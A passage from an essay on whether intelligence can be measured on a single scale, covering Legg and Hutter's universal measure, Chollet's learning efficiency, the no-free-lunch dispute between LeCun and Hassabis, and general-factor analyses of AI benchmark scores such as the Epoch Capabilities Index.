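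Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

The measure ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would do. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

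Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The choice of weights is harder to fix. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at 100 or below account for almost all of the score. An agent could therefore do badly in nearly every environment and still rank high.

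The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs, since a program that is short on one may be long on another. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the *reference machine*. Changing it alters the length of any program by no more than a fixed number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

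*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. It considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

1. AIXI has to make some first move. Imagine an environment where that move brings no reward ever again, while any other first move brings the maximum reward for ever.
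2. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight.
3. By the new measure AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999.

A similar construction can bring an agent that does nothing as close as we like to the top score.

These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried by studying how easily machines can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but someone has to choose the standard machine.

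The choice of machine matters much less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when a program predicts a sequence. But an agent that acts may never recover from one bad move, or may never try the move that would have corrected its mistaken beliefs.

Legg and Hutter's formula derives the weights from a machine, but the choice of machine is also arbitrary. They may be right that most ordinary machines would rank capable agents in much the same order, but nobody has proved it.

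Dominance cannot rank all agents either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all the environments a computer could simulate. If two agents make different choices in some situation, one possible environment gives the first agent's choice the maximum reward forever and the second agent's choice nothing, and another does the reverse. Few people would care about such environments, and we can still say that one agent dominates another on a few ordinary tasks. But no agent can be "better at everything" unless "everything" refers to a limited set of tasks.

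### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for an absolute scale. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that for now the only range we can sensibly use is the one that matters to humans. He also objects to measuring skill alone. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Each task contributes roughly

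value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure averages this over the chosen tasks. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when the final test demands more than the practice did. Prior knowledge and experience both measure how much relevant information the system has had about the solution.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.5. Before we multiply by skill and value, the faster learner scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the slower one scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

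The formula does not specify how much each task should count, and Chollet says these values are subjective. He also restricts comparisons to systems that can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill, which would exclude most comparisons between a person and a nutcracker. But he would still count a system as smarter than humans if it learned human tasks more efficiently than people do or learned a wider range of tasks.

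*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. A program that needed ten million practice games to become unbeatable would score badly on Chollet's measure despite its skill. Legg and Hutter make a related point about computing resources. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain.

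### Separating ability from generality

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use two numbers instead of one. They plot how often an agent succeeds at each level of difficulty. *Capability* is the area under this curve. *Generality* is high if the agent succeeds at nearly everything up to some level and fails at nearly everything beyond it. If *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, then

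capability Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, and generality = 1/√(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

Two hypothetical agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. One solves every task up to 5 and none above it, and the other solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. For the first agent, *M* is 12.5, so the square root is zero and generality is infinite. For the second, *M* is 25, so the square root is 5 and generality is 0.2.

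If two agents both have perfect generality, the more capable one can solve every task that the other can. It therefore dominates the other, and we can rank them without choosing any weights.

With real agents, a task's difficulty does not always predict success. In a comparison of 48 people and 12 programs on puzzles that involved continuing a series of letters, two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet scored very well for capability. But they were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed on easy ones with a different pattern. In a test of memory for up to 72 smells, most rats had low generality, meaning that the number of smells a rat had to remember was a poor guide to whether it would answer correctly.

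These results depend on how the researchers measure difficulty. When they compared 419 programs for identifying species of iris, a neural network was the most capable by one measure of difficulty and a much simpler linear method was by another. The problem is worse for very different minds, since finding a buried seed is hard for a person and easy for a nutcracker. For the letter puzzles, the team used a measure related to program length, which matched fairly well how difficult people found them. But that measure again depends on the choice of reference machine.

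### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against what they call linear models, which rank all minds on one scale. They say that for any way of calculating an overall score, there would be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds like ours *familiar intelligence* and AI *strange intelligence*, because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Strangeness here means difference from us, not a level of ability. An octopus has a stranger mind than a dog, but that doesn't tell us which animal is cleverer. They warn against judging a strange mind by one test. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't prove that an image classifier generally lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that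 people do. A high IQ score is also weak evidence that a language model has broad abilities, because any link between IQ and other abilities was found in humans.

Their case against a precise overall score is convincing, but they go too far in saying that a plausible alternative will always give a very different result. For example, no set of positive weights puts A ahead of C. They also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and that comparison between very different minds hardly depends on the weights.

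Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept the idea of general intelligence. In their view, a mind is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments, and generality varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions. They expect AI to keep a mixture of strengths and weaknesses rather than surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. That may be a good forecast, but it does not follow from the lack of a single scale, because one mind could still be ahead of another on all the dimensions we care about.

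Proponents of the argument from niche-adapted minds say that a single score loses a great deal of information when different abilities are only weakly correlated. To show that the correlations are weak, they rely partly on Howard Gardner's account of human intelligences. This is poor evidence, because the intellectual abilities on Gardner's list do correlate in people. Comparisons between distantly related species support their claim better. A single score may therefore be a fair summary for one group of minds and a bad one for another, and researchers have to measure the correlations to find out which.

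### How much more intelligent

C ranks above A, but how far above depends on the weights. C's total is about 1.2 times A's with the first set of weights in the table and 2.1 times with the second.

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an *interval scale*, equal steps represent equal amounts. A rise from 1°C to 2°C is the same as a rise from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio scale*, such as temperature in kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

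A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that we can put AI systems in rough order of capability but have no interval scale for it, and that the same is true of many human abilities. Zinedine Zidane was a better footballer than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but no natural unit measures the two gaps. Running speed does have a good scale, on which someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10 per cent faster is not 10 per cent better at football.

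Test scores can rank people without showing how much better one is than another. A person who gets six answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50 per cent better. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI benchmark scores, also gets its intervals from an assumption about the shape of a curve. Chess ratings do better, because a player's strength can be defined so that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so this definition would make them infinitely better at chess, which is an odd conclusion.

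Claims that intelligence will double or grow exponentially therefore need more than a ranking. We can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps without a full interval scale. In the essay's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is much larger. Similarly, if a fourth mind dominated C, its lead over A would be larger than C's lead over A, whatever the units.

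Better theory might eventually provide the units. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so early thermometers gave different readings, and scientists reached a true temperature scale only by improving their theories and instruments together. The essay presents a similar result for AI as something to hope for but not to expect soon. Early thermometer readings differed only slightly, and scientists could check them against the freezing and boiling points of water. Measures of AI progress differ even in the shape of the trend they show, and there are few fixed points for checking them.

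A composite score can be useful without being a perfect scale. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If people took tests of running, swimming and sit-ups, their results would probably all correlate, and a coach could sensibly call one person fitter than another without an exact rule for weighing a sprint against a marathon. But even a very fit person could not cope with the surface of Venus.

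Economic output is another composite, weighted by prices. Suppose a country makes 100 loaves and 10 phones one year, and 100 loaves and 20 phones the next. A loaf costs £1 in both years, while the price of a phone falls from £10 to £5. At the old prices, output grows by 50 per cent, from £200 to £300. At the new prices, it grows by 33 per cent, from £150 to £200. Output clearly rises, since the country makes more phones and just as many loaves, but the size of the rise depends on which year's prices we use.

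The essay describes economic measures as the least bad way to track AI, because they measure something people care about. We could weight any mind's abilities the same way, by what people pay for them. The total would measure how useful that mind is to buyers, and a nutcracker's memory for buried seeds would add almost nothing to it.

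## Whether any finite mind can be general: the no-free-lunch argument

Some AI researchers object to the word "general" as well as to the idea of a single scale. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that no mind with limited resources can be general, and that people only seem to be. They want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do whatever people can.

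1. Evolution specialised the human mind for survival in the physical world. People overlook this because they can't easily imagine the tasks that are beyond them.
2. Even the best human performance can be poor. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but programs that are fairly easy to write play far better.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no method is best on every problem.
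4. A system with finite resources does better if it concentrates them on a few tasks, as a species does when it adapts to a niche.
5. AI researchers should therefore aim for fast adaptation to important tasks, and not for generality.

They call the new goal *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure the intelligence by how quickly the system learns, but do not say how to decide which tasks are useful.

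### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The paper followed a public dispute. LeCun was a guest on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, a 15 December 2025 episode co-hosted by Shwartz-Ziv. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible sequences of moves.

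Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because a system like the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

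Chess is weak evidence that people are narrow. Machines play it better than people do, but generality concerns how many kinds of task a mind can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and not "objectively". But if losing to a better player makes someone bad at chess, then today's best program would also become bad at chess once a stronger one was written.

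LeCun and his co-authors have better evidence in Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered chess and calculus long before they could move around as well as a cat. This suggests that evolution gave people special equipment for moving and seeing. But people also learn calculus, so the paradox doesn't show that this equipment is all they have.

The claim about blind spots is hard to test, because nobody can list the tasks that people cannot imagine. The paper's examples, such as echolocation and complicated statistics, are weaknesses that people have noticed and built instruments or methods to overcome.

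LeCun gave a more mathematical version in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. Recognising something means answering yes to some patterns and no to the rest, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide the patterns like this. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

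That is true, but it is true of every physical object. Writing down the answers for an arbitrary function of this kind would take 2^1,000,000 entries, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Nearly all of these functions are also patternless lists that nobody would have reason to learn.

Hassabis's comparison of brains with computers also shows less than he suggests. He describes brains as approximate *Turing machines*, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is far from obvious, and that even if it is true, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

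A laptop with enough memory can run any program, but it will not find the right one by itself. If brains are like Turing machines, any computable skill is possible for them in principle, but we can infer very little from this about how many skills a person could learn in a lifetime.

### What the theorem proves

David Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. A year later Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved one for search. In their version, a problem is a function *f* that gives every option a cost, such as the length of each route a delivery van could take. A search method tries *m* different options one at a time, and can use the costs it has already found to choose the next option. For any two methods *a* and *b*,

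Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sums run over every possible *f*, and P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that method *a* finds the sequence of costs *d* in its first *m* tries. The two sides are equal for every sequence, so all methods have the same average score, however we score the results. Over all possible problems, a method that looks for short routes does no better than one that looks for long routes or one that chooses at random.

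The theorem for learning is easier to check by hand. Suppose someone knows which of several mushrooms are edible and has to guess whether two untried ones are. There are four possibilities, and the table gives the share of correct answers for two of the possible guesses.

| The truth | Guess: both edible | Guess: only the first edible |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 100% | 50% |
| Only the first edible | 50% | 100% |
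| Only the second edible | 50% | 0% |
| Neither edible | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The other two guesses also average 50 per cent. Any method of guessing, from studying a thousand mushrooms to tossing a coin, does equally well, because all four possibilities fit everything seen so far and the average counts them equally.

Scientists often choose between prediction methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that a scientist who always kept the worst one would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

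Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no general-purpose method works best on every problem. That follows, but it is no reason to prefer a specialist. A method that beats chance on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse than chance on the rest, so the specialist and the generalist perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

### Structure that many problems share

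The result depends on treating every possibility as equally likely. Suppose instead that the two untried mushrooms look like edible ones, and that mushrooms that look alike are usually alike in other ways. The probability that both are edible might then be 0.7, with a probability of 0.1 for each of the other three possibilities. Someone who guesses that both are edible will get 80 per cent of the answers right on average, compared with 20 per cent for someone who guesses that neither is.

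A method's expected score is its average score over all problems, weighted by the probability of meeting each one. Wolpert describes this as how well the method is "aligned" with the world. He says nobody should read the no-free-lunch theorems as advocating the assumption that all problems are equally likely. He and Macready had already granted in 1997 that no class of problems people actually face fits that assumption.

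Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that fairly short programs can reproduce the data from real problems in very different fields. This would be extremely improbable if all data were equally likely, because at most about one in 524,000 strings of 0s and 1s of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Yet the researchers compressed the correct answers for most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of images, to well below their original size.

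They then tested whether a learner built for one field could exploit this simplicity in others. They used a convolutional network, a program for images built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turning each column into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The network still made good predictions about new cases. Based on their calculations, the researchers attribute almost all of this success to a general preference for simple answers.

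LeCun had imagined a similar mismatch in people. He said that a baby with a device in its optic nerve that shuffled the signals would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours. He may well be right, but the experiment with tables suggests that a learner with specialised wiring can still be good at problems the wiring does not suit.

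The preference for simplicity doesn't seem to come only from training. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, but even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

A single learner can also contain many specialised methods and test which one suits a new problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a learner could choose among 100 million methods using only 20,000 test cases. With more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen method's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test cases. The new cases must come from the same source as the test cases, but no one needs to know in advance which method will work.

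Wolpert replied to earlier work of this kind that it assumes simple problems are more likely, an assumption consistent with his theorem. He and Macready also point out that structure alone does not justify any particular method, because the method has to match the structure. They are right about the logic, and no proof can guarantee that the world will stay simple. But whether one learner can succeed in many fields is a question about the actual world, and Goldblum's experiments are evidence that it can. The experiments do not show that such a learner could solve everything. Goldblum's team notes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out some quite simple procedures.

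### When finite resources force a choice

The best argument for specialisation is that resources are limited. It doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorem, because Wolpert and Macready count only how many options a method tries, not its running time. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few will beat it. They add that planning for arbitrary environments can take impossible amounts of computation, a form of the combinatorial explosion that Cosmides and Tooby described.

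They also draw on ecology, citing Forister and colleagues (2012), who wrote mainly about insects and plants, for the view that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They cite Futuyma and Moreno (1988) for the point that selection tends to favour specialists because an improvement in one niche often makes an organism worse in another. For example, no beak can be both thick enough to crack seeds well and thin enough to reach easily into flowers. Generalists still survive. A rat can live on many foods, which helps when one runs out.

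A mind also differs from a beak because what it learns for one task can help with another. Suppose a learner divides 100 units of effort equally among *n* tasks, and a share *s* of the effort it spends on each task also counts towards every other. Its effective effort on each task is

(100/*n*) × [1 + *s*(*n* − 1)].

If the tasks have nothing in common, *s* is 0, and a learner with 100 units and 100 tasks has only one unit for each. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this case. If *s* is one half, the learner has 50.5 units for each task, and never fewer than 50 however many tasks we add. A specialist that uses all 100 units on one task would still do better at that task. But a generalist with 200 units would have 101 for every task, while a hundred specialists would need 10,000 units between them.

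In reality, *s* varies from one pair of tasks to another. Practising a memory task hardly improves adults' reasoning, so *s* is close to zero for that pair, but learning to read helps with history, law and cookery. *s* can also be negative. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a network on several tasks can help when they share structure, but warn of *negative transfer*, in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters.

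Trade-offs are most severe when tasks need conflicting solutions and the budget cannot grow. They also matter when only the best performer succeeds, as in a chess match. When tasks have a lot in common, a generalist can make up for its divided effort with a larger budget, or by applying what it learns from one task to another where experience is scarce. An AI company can increase a system's budget by buying more computers, but the human brain already uses a lot of energy and could not easily double in size.

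Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold at proteins, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. They concede a great deal with that exception, because a model with specialised parts can still handle many kinds of problem as a whole. Some AI models already send each input to a few specialised components, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as a form of specialisation.

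### Universal, general and human-range competence

Much of this dispute comes from using "general" in different senses. *Universal competence* means doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate, the range that Legg and Hutter's formula covers. No finite mind has it, and Hassabis does not claim otherwise. *General competence* is the ability to learn to solve many unrelated kinds of problems. It comes in degrees, so people can have far more of it than a chess program without having an unlimited amount.

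*Human-range competence* is the ability to do whatever people can do. Hassabis defines AGI this way, requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). No single person has all of these capabilities, but people collectively do, so a finite amount of brain is enough for the whole range. Whether one system can have them all with reasonable resources depends on how much the tasks have in common.

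Goldfeder and colleagues object that it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then use people as the example of it. This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. Their own goal, a superhuman adaptable intelligence that could learn to beat people at everything they do, is at least as broad. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to it as much as to AGI, because no system learns better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only useful tasks, and defenders of general intelligence can do the same.

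## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can compare AI models' results on useful tasks to study how much those tasks have in common. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models, and developers publish results on dozens of them. Statisticians can treat the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests, then look for a general factor as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

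One way to do this is *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. Suppose a group of models takes a maths test and a coding test, both scaled to have the same spread, and the scores correlate at 0.8. The first component is the sum of the two scores, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. The second is the difference between them, which separates models that are relatively better at maths from those relatively better at coding and accounts for the other 10 per cent. With more tests, a computer finds the best weights for the first component, then the best weights for a second that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

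### How large the factor is

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. Their general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, as Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

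Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor. Unlike principal component analysis, their method is designed to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so the two methods' percentages are not strictly comparable.

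Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, but 19 models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these models' scores, and the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it.

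These figures are much higher than the 40 to 60 per cent usual for people. By the formula used for animal tests, Krakauer's 90 per cent on five tests implies an average correlation between tests of about 0.88, compared with about 0.36 for a typical human battery. But AI models differ from one another far more than the people in most studies do, and a more varied sample makes a general factor look stronger.

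The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to newer models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. But with only four models, even four unrelated tests would typically give a first component of about 60 per cent, so the lower figure is almost no evidence that the factor had weakened.

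A better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models from each of two earlier periods. The share fell from 92 per cent in the first period to 77 per cent in the second, which Krakauer attributes to developers starting to specialise. But average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and correlations can weaken simply because models have less room to differ as scores approach the maximum.

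Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another, but removing the component would produce nearly the same average even without trade-offs. If we subtract each student's overall average from their marks in five subjects, the remainders add up to zero, so a high remainder in one subject requires low ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary equally in all five subjects, their average correlation must be −0.25. The pairs of benchmarks that remained positively correlated may be more informative, such as competition maths with science and school arithmetic with programming.

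*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a wider range of benchmarks, including some that test whether a model can operate a computer or play a game. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and all its weights are positive. The second component is much smaller and of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are good at long practical tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

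### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much of the variation, a single number for each model may be a useful summary. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Simply averaging scores would not work, because hardly any two models have taken the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right. The method instead gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and predicts

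score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *α* is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88 per cent, and a model one unit less capable should score 12 per cent.

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the known scores. We can then compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take. Chess ratings similarly let us compare players who have never played each other.

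Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability as a single number, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose one number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully represent a model's capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. The capability estimates also closely tracked the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Some of that agreement may exist only because both measures have risen over time.

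Some of the prediction errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

According to Epoch AI, the index now combines 41 benchmarks on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

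Epoch AI has also begun to publish the probability that one model is more capable than another. For GPT-6 Astra, the probability is 72 per cent against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 per cent against Claude Fable 5.1. These figures include uncertainty about each model's position on the scale, but Epoch AI calculates them by assuming the scale is valid.

The ranking of models can change when Epoch AI calculates the index for one subject at a time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores from before a recent change in method. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A different mixture of benchmarks could therefore have reversed their overall order.

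### What could produce the factor without a shared ability

Later models tend to be better at everything, so AI scores could correlate for much the same reason that test scores can correlate among monkeys of mixed ages. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the median is almost as high across subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79). But it warns that benchmarks will correlate more strongly when their results cover many years of models than when they cover only a few months.

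To remove the effect of time, Krakauer calculated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen, then compared models by how far they were above or below the trend for their release date. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations were still positive. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore usually scored above it on the others.

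Size could have the same effect as time. Developers measure a model's size by its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, and larger models usually do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 freely available models with between under 1 billion and over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 sets of multiple-choice questions on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and working out what shape a piece of code would draw. The average correlation between the tests was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for size. The figures imply that the first component's share fell from about 62 to 49 per cent.

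Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion, but the case against it is weaker than Kearns suggests. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tests shared, and model size could explain 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But Kearns had also transformed the scores in this version, to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top and bottom. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the factors split in almost the same way, so the transformation is enough to explain the split.

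Adjusting for size or date can also remove part of the general ability that the analysis is meant to detect. For example, larger models might be better at everything because size increases that ability.

Many of the models are also closely related. Kearns's data came from a leaderboard with over 4,500 models but only 64 basic designs. Related models provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones would, just as chimpanzees and bonobos do not count as two separate cases in studies of brain size.

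Another possible cause is the training data. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more chemistry, law and poetry could do better on tests of all three even if it learned each subject separately. Test scores in Thomson's model likewise correlate without a general ability. Some of the training text may also include benchmark questions with their answers. Models trained on more of these questions would then score higher on many benchmarks without becoming more able.

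Finally, developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. The Gemini 3 announcement listed results on 19 of them. A company with a large budget can pay for better training data in every subject, and its scores will rise together even if work on one subject doesn't help with the others. People taking an intelligence test have no comparable sponsor trying to raise all their scores.

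### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

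Both worlds would produce a strong first component. In the deep world, though, making a model better at coding would also make it better at maths, and even at odd tasks that nobody had trained it to do, while in the contingent world the gains would stay in coding. If ours is the deep world, progress in one area will help to produce progress in others. If it is contingent, models can keep improving on every benchmark only while companies can afford the data and computing power for each improvement.

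DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then outdid specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Lee's more recent figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 fit this pattern. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement spread to other areas. But they might still buy such data in a fairly deep world if it also raised general ability.

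Any lasting difference in models' relative strengths is enough to rule out the pure deep world, but effort on one task could still count partly towards others. In the earlier formula for a learner that divides its effort between tasks, *s* was the share of effort on one task that also counts towards another. It would be 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent one, and we can't determine from the benchmark correlations where it lies between them.

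Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the results follow the general factor. Such tasks are hard to identify because outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data. Researchers also focus on benchmarks where the best models do badly, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is. A more direct test would be to train a model on one task and measure its performance on others.

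### People and models on the same axes

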